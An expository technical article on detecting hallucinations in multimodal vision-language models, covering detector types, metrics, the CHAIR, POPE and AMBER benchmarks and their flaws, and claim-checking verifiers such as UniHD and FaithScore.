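# Detecting individual hallucinations in multimodal models, as a complement to benchmark scores

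## What multimodal hallucination is and what a detector outputs

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in or produces more than one medium, such as text together with images, video or sound. The best-studied kind, the vision-language model, takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about medical scans. Sometimes the models hallucinate, meaning that their answers contain things the image does not support. A benchmark runs a model on a fixed set of test items and reports how often it hallucinates. A detector instead takes one answer, or part of one, and scores how likely it is to be hallucinated. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, describe such detection as a practical complement to benchmarks.

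### From image to answer

Most vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a projection layer and a language decoder (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, *HALP*, 2026). The encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches then reduces them to 256. Each of these represents an area of 56 × 56 pixels, so a small object may share its vector with its surroundings.

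The projection layer converts these vectors into the format that the decoder uses for text. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the converted image vectors are called visual tokens. They usually go before the question's tokens, so the decoder receives a single sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that some designs instead keep the image vectors separate and connect them to the text through extra layers.

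The decoder is a stack of layers, 34 in the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Each layer computes a new vector, called the hidden state, for every position in the sequence. Information moves between positions through attention. For a given position, the layer compares the position's vector with itself and with the vectors at earlier positions, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and forms a weighted sum over those positions. When the model produces the word "apple", we can read off how much weight falls on the visual tokens and how much on the words already in the answer. Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, so each word has many attention patterns.

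After the last layer, the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, either the likeliest or by a weighted random draw, appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure until the answer ends. For visual tokens v and answer tokens t₁ to tₙ, and leaving the question out of the notation, the probability of a whole answer is

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v).

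Every factor after the first depends on both the image and the words so far, and neither the formula nor training fixes how much each counts. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that the training objective covers only the text and leaves out the visual tokens, so the image matters to training only where it helps predict the next word. The model can therefore produce a plausible sentence instead of an accurate one. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) uses the term "language prior" for cases where the text alone makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one. It also describes errors that start from the image, such as calling a lemon purple when the picture shows a lemon and an eggplant.

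### What counts as a hallucination

The survey by Chen and colleagues defines hallucination as any inconsistency between the generated content and either the input or established world knowledge. A faithfulness error conflicts with the input, and a factuality error conflicts with world knowledge. The definition also covers text-to-image models that produce an image inconsistent with the prompt.

For example, a photograph might show a kitchen table with three red apples in a bowl, a blue mug to the right of the bowl, and a postcard of the glass pyramid at the Louvre leaning against the wall. Suppose a model describes it this way: "Five green apples and a banana lie in a bowl. A mug stands to the left of it, near a postcard of the Egyptian pyramids." The survey would class "five" and "a banana" as object-level errors, which concern what objects there are and how many. "Green" is an attribute-level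 error because the object is right but its property is wrong. "To the left" is a scene-level error, a class that covers relations between objects, events and the overall setting. Mistaking the Louvre pyramid for the Egyptian pyramids is a factuality error, and is one of the survey's own examples.

That last case could also reasonably be called a faithfulness error, since a glass pyramid does not look like a stone one. Other researchers sort the errors differently. Park and colleagues separate relations between objects from errors about the setting. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, use the labels invention, mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting and other, which puts "five" and "a banana" in different classes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the field is still working out its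 categories. Results on "object errors" from two papers may therefore cover different errors.

A working definition also has to settle how to treat omissions, hedges and claims that the image cannot confirm. Mickus and colleagues address all three in the annotation instructions for SHEEP, their collection of 20,000 answers in four languages with the hallucinated passages marked. Annotators judge answers only against the image, and for correctness rather than completeness. An answer that never mentions the mug therefore contains no hallucination, although "there is no mug" would be one. Annotators leave hedged wording such as "it looks like" unmarked, because the researchers regard expressed uncertainty as desirable. They do mark factual claims that nobody can verify from the image. Under this rule "I. M. Pei designed the pyramid on the postcard" is a hallucination even though it is true,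 whereas it would not be one under the survey's definition. A detector trained on such labels may well flag true statements, and those flags will count as correct when scored against the labels.

### What a detector judges, and when

A detector can score a whole answer, a claim, a span or a token. A claim is a single checkable statement, such as "the apples are green", and a span is a stretch of characters or words in the answer. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits answers into segments and segments into claims. It labels a segment hallucinated if any of its claims is false, and an answer hallucinated if any of its segments is. Larger units are therefore more likely to be labelled hallucinated. If an answer held ten claims and each had an independent 5 percent chance of being false, about 40 percent of such answers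 would contain at least one false claim.

A verdict on a long answer also gives the reader little help in locating the error. Captions in the HalLoc dataset average 57.5 words, of which 2.7 are hallucinated, so flagging an entire caption casts doubt on about 55 words that are fine. Park and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 insert these errors deliberately, so the figures describe the dataset rather than the behavior of any particular model. The dataset's short answers to questions average barely more than one word, so flagging the whole answer is practically the same as flagging the hallucinated word.

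Span detection aims to fill this gap. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems had to give every character of an answer a probability of belonging to a hallucinated span, and to name the type of error. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which describes one entry, illustrates the task with a picture of three apples and the answer "There are five apples and a banana". The correct output marks "five" as miscounting and "a banana" as invention, and leaves the rest unmarked.

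The task requires probabilities because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. In one SHEEP item, the model is asked in French what the black sheep is doing and answers that it is grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked *mouton noir* ("black sheep") as invented. Only one, who marked the entire answer, included the article before it. The target value is therefore 1 for the noun and its adjective and one third for the article.

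Token-level detectors score each token, the unit in which the model produces text. This is convenient for software but awkward for readers, because a word may consist of several tokens, and someone has to choose a rule for combining their scores. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the score of an object's first token.

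The units a detector can score depend on when it runs. The method in *HALP* passes the image and question through the model once and estimates the risk from the model's internal vectors before the first answer token is generated. This can save the computation needed to generate a bad answer, but there are no claims to score yet, so the score can only apply to the upcoming answer as a whole. Park and colleagues designed their detector to run during generation and mark tokens as they appear. Detectors that run afterwards can check complete sentences with slower tools, but the user has to wait longer for a checked answer.

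### Black-box and white-box access

A black-box detector uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It may compare several answers to the same question, or pass a claim to a verifier, a separate model or tool that checks the claim against the image. A white-box detector uses internal signals, such as attention weights and hidden states, that the model computes while answering. This requires access that commercial providers rarely give. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, therefore describes white-box detectors as more applicable to open models than to models available only through a provider's interface.

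Papers disagree on whether detectors that use token probabilities are black-box. These probabilities are internal signals, since the model computes them while generating text and the finished text does not contain them. But commercial interfaces often return them without exposing any other internal signals, as *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) points out. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) puts detectors that use them in a separate "gray-box" class, while the study of internal signals by Chen and colleagues counts such detectors as black-box. Comparing "black-box" results between papers therefore requires checking what information the detectors used.

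According to the survey, black-box methods are easier to deploy and carry over better to new models, but their results depend on the quality of the external models they use. White-box methods can help trace where an error arose and may also be more accurate. Lawal and colleagues compared nine detectors on questions about images of the digestive tract, and the only white-box method came first on all five models. It was also the only detector they trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, so access to hidden states may not fully explain its lead.

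### Scores, flags and how to count mistakes

Lawal and colleagues define a detector as a function h that gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold τ. The detector flags an answer as suspect if its score exceeds τ. Many detectors use other scales. For example, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, a common score, has no upper limit. Even a score between 0 and 1 need not be a probability, since 0.8 may mean only that the answer looks more suspect than one scored 0.6.

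Once the threshold is set, four counts describe the detector's performance. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 claims, 100 of which are hallucinated.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of hallucinated claims that the detector flags, in the example 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of correct claims that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are hallucinated, here 80 of 170, or 47 percent. More than half of the flags are therefore wrong, even though sensitivity and specificity are fairly high. This happens because correct claims are nine times as common as hallucinated ones, and precision changes with that ratio.

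Any one of these figures can mislead on its own. In their 2024 work on unified detection, Chen and colleagues compared two detectors built on models that are now old. The first was Google's Gemini, which checked claims about images without examples or tools. The second was their own system, UniHD, which gave OpenAI's GPT-4V evidence from tools such as an object detector and a web search. Precision was nearly the same, at 83.2 percent for Gemini and 82.5 percent for UniHD, but sensitivity was 42 percent for Gemini and 85 percent for UniHD. Gemini flagged few claims and was usually right when it did, but it missed more than half of the hallucinations. Because it flagged fewer claims, its specificity was higher, at 89 percent compared with 78 percent for UniHD.

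Scoring UniHD on segments instead of claims raised its sensitivity to 91 percent and lowered its specificity to 71 percent. A single flagged claim is enough to flag a segment, so a segment with several claims has more chances of a false alarm.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", evaluates a detector's scores without setting a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. The 100 hallucinated and 900 correct claims above form 90,000 such pairs, and the AUROC is the share that the detector orders correctly, with each tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector can also fall below 0.5. RadFlag, which compares an answer with other answers from the same model to the same question, scored 0.37 on one medical model in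 the endoscopy comparison. The hallucinated answers there tended to agree with the repeated answers more than the correct ones did, so RadFlag ranked them as safer.

### Detecting an error and preventing it

A detector attaches a score to an answer without changing the answer or making the model hallucinate less. The score helps only if a person or system acts on it. The system can replace a suspect answer with "I do not know", an option *EnsemHalDet* (2026) mentions, or send the answer to a person or to a slower check. Prevention changes the model or its data so that fewer errors arise. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of text models, treats prevention separately from detection and from mitigation, which reduces errors in an existing system.

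One reason to detect hallucinations is that prevention may not eliminate them. Chen and colleagues, the Princeton group behind the study of internal signals, consider it unlikely that anyone will remove hallucinations from vision-language models altogether, because these models work statistically. A single system can also combine detection and prevention. *VIB-Probe* (2026) first estimates the risk of a hallucination from the outputs of the attention heads and, where the risk is high, turns down the few heads most closely linked to it. If the first step misses a hallucination, the answer goes out unchanged, and if it raises a false alarm, the second step interferes with a correct answer.

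## What a benchmark score says about a single answer

A benchmark score is an average, but someone using a multimodal model usually wants to know about one answer. How much the average helps depends on how the benchmark computes it. CHAIR (2018), POPE (2023) and AMBER (2023) illustrate the main methods.

### How CHAIR, POPE and AMBER compute their scores

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) introduced CHAIR to find objects that a caption mentions but the image does not contain. It uses photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection in which annotators marked objects of 80 kinds. A program splits each caption into words and maps them to these 80 kinds with a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program then compares the mentioned objects with the image's reference list, which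 combines the annotators' marks with objects named in human-written captions. Using either source alone made the measured hallucination rate too high, because people leave objects out of their captions and annotators mark a "dining table" but not a coffee table.

CHAIR has two versions, one for object mentions and one for captions:

CHAIRᵢ = false object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one false object ÷ all captions

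In one of the paper's examples, a model describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image contains no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is false, so its CHAIRᵢ is 0.33 and its CHAIRₛ is 1. Across the whole test set, the captioning models of 2018 put a false object in 7.4 to 17.7 percent of their captions.

CHAIR depends heavily on the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) tested LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. Its CHAIRᵢ was 10.5 percent when they asked for a "short caption" and 18.8 percent when they asked for a "brief description". They therefore designed POPE, which replaces captions with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It has 500 images with six questions each, three about objects in the image and three about absent objects. One version picks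 the absent objects at random, another picks the most common objects in the collection, and the "adversarial" version picks those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image.

POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes".

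*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. It has 1,004 images, annotated with 337 kinds of object. Models describe each image freely and answer about 14,200 yes/no questions on objects, their attributes and whether two objects touch. For the descriptions, AMBER reports CHAIR, Hal (the share of descriptions with at least one false object) and Cover (the share of the annotated objects that a description mentions). It includes Cover because a model could avoid errors by mentioning very little. The overall score is the average of 100 − CHAIR and the F1 on the questions, both in percent. GPT-4V scored highest of the nine models, at 91.4, with a CHAIR of 4.6 and an F1 of 87.4.

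Those models are long out of date, but the benchmarks are still in use. Vo (2026) notes that no single measure has become standard and that researchers usually report CHAIR and POPE alongside other tests. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, far longer than the captions of 2018. *SAKED* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce hallucinations, compares methods on POPE and reports a best average F1 of 0.85.

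### From a rate to an answer

Suppose two models each write 100 captions, and every caption names 10 objects. Model A makes one false mention in each of 50 captions, and Model B makes five in each of 10 captions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Object mentions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False mentions | 50 | 50 |
| CHAIRᵢ | 5% | 5% |
| Captions with a false object | 50 | 10 |
| CHAIRₛ | 50% | 10% |

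The models are equally good by the first measure. Model A is five times as bad by the second, although a bad caption from model B is wrong about half of what it names. Neither score identifies the wrong captions. The people who run the benchmark can use their reference lists to find them, but only for the test images.

The two rates can also rank real models differently. In the AMBER results, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL, an open model from Alibaba (4.6 versus 5.5 percent), but more of its descriptions contained a false object (30.7 versus 23.6 percent). GPT-4V's descriptions also covered more of the annotated objects (67 versus 49 percent), so they probably gave it more chances to make a mistake.

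Length matters in the same way for claims, as in the earlier example of ten-claim answers. With eight claims and the same independent 5 percent error rate, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34.

If the errors are not independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one could be from 5 percent, if all eight claims are always right or wrong together, to 40 percent, if no answer contains two errors.

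Errors in real answers often occur together. Wang and colleagues found that false objects frequently appear in the middle and later parts of descriptions, and they suggest that one error may lead to the next. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) studied this effect in conversations, where a model treats its own earlier mistake as fact. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, found that early errors grow over later turns as models rely more on previous text and less on the image.

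Images also differ in difficulty, so errors tend to occur together even if none causes another. If 1 percent of claims are false for half of the images and 9 percent for the other half, the average is still 5 percent. But an eight-claim answer has an 8 percent chance of containing an error if the image is easy and a 53 percent chance if it is hard. The user can't tell from the average alone which kind of image they have.

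### An average and a single case

This difference can be put in symbols. For an input x and an output y, let e(x, y) be 1 if the output contains an error and 0 if it does not. A benchmark estimates

R = the average of e(x, y) over a fixed distribution of inputs and the model's outputs for them.

A detector tries to estimate

r(x, y) = P(e = 1 | x, y),

the probability of an error given this particular input and output. Strictly speaking, the answer in question is already right or wrong, and the probability reflects what the detector cannot establish from its evidence.

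If r is accurate, its average over the benchmark's distribution equals R, but an inaccurate r can have the same average. For example, a detector that gave every claim a score of 0.05 would exactly match a benchmark rate of 5 percent, but its AUROC would be only 0.5. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) describes CHAIRᵢ as the probability that a generated object is a hallucination. That is correct for an object picked at random from all the test captions, but not necessarily for a particular object, such as the banana in one caption.

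R also changes with the inputs. Rohrbach and colleagues repeated their test on a version of MSCOCO whose test captions contained pairs of objects that had not occurred together in training. The share of captions with a false object rose from 8.4 to 11.3 percent for one model and from 15.4 to 21.3 percent for another. Users whose pictures differ from the test set may therefore see a different error rate, and estimating it would require the model's outputs on those pictures.

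### Known weaknesses

A tendency to answer "yes" raises a model's score on yes/no questions. On two versions of POPE, the early model MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question. Half of those answers were right and it missed no object that was present, so its precision was 50 percent, its recall 100 percent and its F1 66.7 percent. The answers carry no information about the image, yet the result looks mediocre rather than worthless.

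A model's tendency to answer "yes" also weakens the evidence that POPE is less sensitive to wording than CHAIR. Li and colleagues tried four versions of the question on LLaVA, and its F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 percent. But LLaVA answered "yes" more than 95 percent of the time, and any model that does so will score close to 66.7 percent regardless of the wording. AMBER avoids this problem by computing precision and recall for "no" answers. mPLUG-Owl had an F1 of 67 to 68 percent on POPE but only 18.9 percent on AMBER, though the two benchmarks also use different questions.

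Evaluation code can misread even a yes-or-no answer. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined code that compares the model's scores for two vocabulary entries, lowercase "yes" and "no". LLaVA-1.5 never produced either entry in 9,000 questions, because it always answered with a leading space and a capital letter, and the vocabulary lists those forms separately. Reading the correct entries raised its F1 on adversarial POPE from 76.1 to 82.2 percent without any change to the model. Five of the six papers they surveyed reported improvements smaller than this difference. None of the six stated how the answers were read, so the papers don't show whether the problem affects their results.

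Some of the reference labels are wrong too. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all of POPE's images. Of the original "yes" labels, 9.3 percent were wrong and 13.8 percent were ambiguous. In one image, annotators had marked a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Of the "no" labels, 1.7 percent were wrong and 4.3 percent were ambiguous, often because the annotators had missed a person in the background or a partly hidden chair. With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 by average F1 fell to tenth.

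Errors in a benchmark's labels can cause a correct answer to count as a hallucination. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single view of the image. By POPE's original labels, 234 of these answers were wrong. By the corrected labels, 137 of the 234 were right, 41 concerned ambiguous cases, and only 56 were real errors. The original labels also understated how well the system's reliability score detects errors. In one configuration, its AUROC rose from 80.5 to 89.6 percent with the corrected labels.

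The object lists are narrow. CHAIR would catch only the banana in the earlier description of the kitchen table. It does not check the number or color of the apples or the position of the mug, and its 80 kinds of object do not include pyramids. AMBER has a longer list and covers attributes and relations, but only in its yes/no questions. In free descriptions it checks only objects, and its program can count the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object. OpenCHAIR, a later benchmark described in a survey by Chen and colleagues, replaces the fixed synonym list with a language model so that it can cover rarer objects.

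Test material can also leak into training data, which may make a model look more reliable than it is on new images. Many benchmarks take their images from MSCOCO, which developers also use for training. Hal-Eval, a benchmark cited in the survey, compares MSCOCO images with web images. Some models, including LLaVA, hallucinated more on the web images, possibly because they had trained on so many MSCOCO images. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent leakage in AMBER by using images without public annotations, but this protection may weaken once a benchmark has been online for years.

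A model may also answer correctly without looking closely at the image. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *MME-Survey* that models can solve many items in existing benchmarks from the text alone. Models do use the image on POPE, since Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing without Looking* that accuracy fell almost to chance without it. But removing a random 75 percent of the visual tokens lowered two models' accuracy by only about 3 percent. When the researchers replaced the object named in the question with an unrelated one, the six models they tested still answered "yes" in 27 to 63 percent of cases, perhaps because the rest of the scene was enough to suggest the original object. A good POPE score is therefore compatible with guessing from context, which is likely to fail on unusual pictures.

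Finally, benchmarks become less informative as models improve. Neuhaus and Hein point out that many models already answer more than 90 percent of POPE's questions correctly, both for present and for absent objects, and that better labels barely change this. As models make fewer real errors, their ranking depends more on label mistakes and scoring details.

### What benchmarks do better, and why they need detectors

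An average is the right measure for some purposes, such as comparing models. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models*, consider benchmarks essential for this. A benchmark tests all models on the same inputs and labels, so a difference in their scores is easier to interpret than a difference in how often a detector flags them, which could also arise because the detector works better on one model than on another. Benchmarks are useful for comparing successive versions of a model for the same reason. On AMBER, CHAIR fell from 21.6 percent for mPLUG-Owl to 10.6 percent for mPLUG-Owl2, and from 11.5 percent for LLaVA to 7.8 percent for LLaVA-1.5. Fu and colleagues note that developers can use such results to decide what to improve next.

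Benchmarks also supply labels for building and testing detectors. *MetaToken* (2024), a detector for image descriptions, uses CHAIR to label each object in a caption as true or hallucinated. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) tests its detector on POPE questions, which have known answers. Any mistakes in the labels carry over to these detectors and their test results.

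Chen and colleagues call detection a complement to benchmarks, but they point out in their survey that benchmarks also depend on detection. Free descriptions, unlike yes/no questions, have no answer key, so an open-ended benchmark needs a procedure for finding errors in the text. That procedure is itself a detector, and the survey lists CHAIR's word matching as both a detection method and a benchmark.

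Newer benchmarks often use a language model for this task. MMHal-Bench uses GPT-4, whose ratings agreed with human annotations in 94 percent of cases. HaELM uses a smaller model trained on 10,000 captions with hallucinations and 10,000 without, which reached 95 percent of the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT. Any errors these detectors make carry over into the benchmark score. According to the survey, open-ended benchmarks are less common than those with fixed answers because hallucinations in free text are hard to detect, and better detectors could help researchers build more of these benchmarks.

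Detecting hallucinations is often easier in a benchmark than in everyday use. CHAIR can check whether the bench is in the photograph because annotators have already recorded what the photograph contains. GAVIE, another method in the survey, gives GPT a detailed written description of the image, including the positions of objects, to compare with the answer. A newly uploaded photograph has no such record, so the detector needs another source of evidence.

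## Checking each claim with separate models

A claim-checking detector splits an answer into claims, turns the claims into questions, gathers evidence with other models such as object detectors, and returns a verdict on each claim. This is a black-box method because it needs only the image and the finished answer.

### From a caption to three verdicts

Suppose the postcard in the earlier kitchen photograph has the words "Musée du Louvre" on it, and a model writes this caption: "Three apples lie in a bowl, a blue mug stands to the left of it, and a postcard shows the Egyptian pyramids." Only the claim about the apples is right. UniHD, a 2024 system by Chen and colleagues, would check the caption in four steps.

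First, a vision-language model splits the caption into three claims. It replaces "to the left of it" with "to the left of the bowl", so that the claim makes sense on its own.

Second, the model writes a query for each tool that could help check a claim, and "none" for the other tools. For the claim about the mug, the queries could include "mug" and "bowl" for the object detector, and a question about which side of the bowl the mug is on.

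Third, the tools run in parallel. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any object name, returns the coordinates of a box around each match. MAERec reads text in the image, and a Google search returns snippets for checking factual claims. UniHD has no special tool for colors, positions or actions, so the vision-language model answers questions about them itself.

Fourth, the same model receives the image, the claims and the evidence, then labels each claim as hallucinated or not and gives a reason. For this caption, the evidence might look like this:

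| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There are three apples in the bowl. | Object detector: three "apple" boxes inside the "bowl" box | Not hallucinated |
| A blue mug stands to the left of the bowl. | Object detector: the mug's box lies further right than the bowl's. Vision-language model: "on the right" | Hallucinated |
| The postcard shows the Egyptian pyramids. | Text reader: "Musée du Louvre". Search: the Louvre is in Paris and has a glass pyramid | Hallucinated |

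The user now knows which two claims to distrust, but not which words in them are wrong. In the mug claim, the mug exists and is blue, and only "left" is wrong. The verdicts are also yes-or-no labels. If the verifier returned scores instead, it would be possible to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee.

### FaithScore, UniHD and their successors

Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, described a simpler design without object detectors or web searches. It starts by separating description from interpretation. In "The image features a white bird, which is likely a swan", it checks the first half and skips the second. ChatGPT then splits the descriptive parts into very small facts about objects, relations, colors, counts and other attributes. The mug claim would yield separate facts for the mug, the bowl, the color and the position, so only one of the four would be false. Finally,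 a vision-language model decides whether the image supports each fact, and

FaithScore = supported facts ÷ all facts.

Answers in the researchers' human evaluation contained 11.3 such facts on average, while CHAIR recognized only 2.4 objects per answer. FaithScore also correlated better with human ratings (0.48, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR). FaithScore took about 4 seconds to evaluate a long answer, whereas a human annotator needed about 212 seconds per answer.

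UniHD added the tools. To test it, Chen and colleagues built MHaluBench, which contains 200 captions, 200 answers to questions about images and 220 generated images. Annotators labelled every claim as hallucinated or not. The most informative comparison is with GPT-4V judging the same claims without tools, after seeing two worked examples. On the captions and answers, macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and for correct claims, was 79.1 percent without tools and 81.6 percent with them.

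The tools therefore added only 2.5 points. They helped most with text in the image and with world knowledge, and hardly at all with attributes, where the tool was GPT-4V itself. The test also used claims that MHaluBench had already split, so the results don't include any errors from the first step.

Newer systems have improved on both designs. In *OmniHallu*, which also covers video and sound, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) have several models vote on most claims about images. On their own image-to-text test, their system reached a macro-F1 of 83.0 percent, compared with 78.9 percent for UniHD running on GPT-4.1. Part of the difference may come from the new system's use of GPT-5.2 to make the final decision.

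The fees for commercial models and the time needed to run tools are another reason to change the design, and Chen and colleagues name both as limitations of UniHD. In OmniHallu, an answer about an image contains 4.2 claims on average, so sending every claim to three models would take about 13 calls per answer. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a small verifier that classifies the clear cases and passes the rest to the larger models. It reduced calls to those models by 66 percent, with little loss of accuracy.

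### Where errors arise

Splitting can change the meaning of a caption. If the third claim became "The postcard shows a pyramid", it would be true and the error would go undetected. The splitter can also invent facts. In a sample of 100 answers, Jing and colleagues found that 2 percent of ChatGPT's facts had no basis in the answer. ChatGPT made more errors when separating description from interpretation, misclassifying 9 percent of the sentence parts. When annotators corrected the facts, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

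Splitting is still worth the risk. Without it, OmniHallu's macro-F1 on image-to-text answers fell from 83.0 to 75.0 percent, a larger drop than removing the vote caused.

The tools can also fail. If one apple partly hides another, the object detector may return only two boxes, and the verifier may then flag a correct count as wrong. Chen and colleagues show one case in which wrong evidence from a tool led GPT-4V to a wrong verdict. Better tools would fix that problem, but in another case GPT-4V kept its original, wrong verdict even though the evidence was right.

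A verifier's errors add up over a long answer, just as hallucinations do. The best verifier in the FaithScore tests, LLaVA-1.5, judged 85 percent of facts correctly. If its errors were independent, it would judge every fact correctly in only about 17 percent of answers that contain eleven facts.

A further problem is that a verifier may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Two models with similar training data could both take the Louvre pyramid for an Egyptian one, and the verifier would then approve the error. Using several verifiers helps only if their errors differ. Suppose three verifiers each misjudge 10 percent of claims. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong with probability

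3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 percent. If all three misjudge the same claims, the vote is still wrong 10 percent of the time.

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) found such shared errors in a different task, comparing pairs of generated images. Three vision-language judges agreed with each other in 74 percent of cases, but their majority verdict matched the human annotators' verdict only slightly more often than expected by chance, mainly because the judges rarely rated two images as equal. To make shared errors less likely, *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), an entry in the span-marking competition described earlier, trained each of its judges on a different set of examples.

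### How reliable general models are as judges

Some studies report high agreement between a general-purpose model and people. For *HALP*, Kogilathota and colleagues used GPT-4 to label hallucinations, and its labels matched the consensus of three experts in 97 percent of 200 cases. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether descriptions of visual puzzles identified the right objects, layout and answer options, and it agreed with human annotators on 92.8 percent of 1,045 descriptions. Because GPT-5.2 had also drafted the reference descriptions, the researchers added a judge from another model family, Claude Opus 4.8, to guard against shared biases.

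Small errors in otherwise good answers are harder to catch. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct answers, such as changing a dalmatian to a labrador, and tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 as judges. In some settings, the judges missed more than half of the errors, although these settings include generated images, on which judges did worse than on text. More reasoning did not consistently help. Judges were more reliable when they compared the correct and altered versions side by side, but someone checking a single new answer has no correct version to compare it with.

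These miss rates may overstate the problem for claim checking. When judges scored an answer on its own, they rated it overall or on broad qualities, and Khan and colleagues counted an error as missed if the relevant scores stayed the same. But a judge can recognize a wrong dog breed without lowering its score, and some judges named an error in their justification but did not reflect it in the score. Asking about each claim separately would avoid this, though it would not help a judge that cannot tell the breeds apart.

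Judges can also rank models well while scoring individual answers badly, so a judge that is good enough for a benchmark may still be a poor detector of hallucinations. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) compared GPT-4o with human annotators on descriptions of scientific figures. Their rankings of four models differed only in the order of two adjacent models (a correlation of 0.80). But GPT-4o's scores differed from the human scores by 9 to 26 points out of 100, depending on the model, while two annotators typically differed by 7.6 points.

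Part of the problem is that judges give too much weight to the text. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links this to a preference for informative answers. According to *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), judges may prefer a detailed answer even when it conflicts with the image, and harmless changes in presentation can make their verdicts unreliable. Mickus and colleagues compared a vision-language judge's labels with those of the SHEEP annotators and found high rates of missed errors and false alarms. The evidence therefore supports using general models to sort answers for review, but not treating their approval as proof that a claim is correct.

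### HalluScope: location, type and cause

In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL specifically to check answers. Each model receives the image, the question and the answer, and copies the answer with tags around the wrong words. Each tag names one of 12 error types. In the researchers' example, "The bright red sports car is parked near a lake", the tags mark "bright red" as a color error, "sports" as an object error and "parked near a lake" as a spatial error.

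HalluScope's labels are finer than those in MHaluBench, which *ZINA* (2025) calls coarse-grained because they apply to whole sentences and claims. Six of HalluScope's twelve hallucination types concern perception, such as misread text or a wrong shape, and the other six concern reasoning, such as a calculation error or a misunderstood question. With a different prompt, the model explains in a few sentences what is wrong, why, and how to correct it.

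The training data come from eight datasets of photographs, documents and mathematical problems. For most of these datasets, the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answered the questions. Gemini 3 Pro then tagged the errors in wrong answers, and inserted and tagged several errors in each right answer. Two datasets already contained answers with hallucinations, which Gemini 3 Pro also tagged. After automatic quality checks, 27,666 training examples remained, 47 percent of them with inserted errors.

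Training had two stages. The model first learned to reproduce the tagged answers. It then produced five tagged versions of each answer, and reinforcement learning made versions with above-average rewards more likely. For correctly formatted output, the reward was

R = 0.7 × overlap × count + 0.3 × type.

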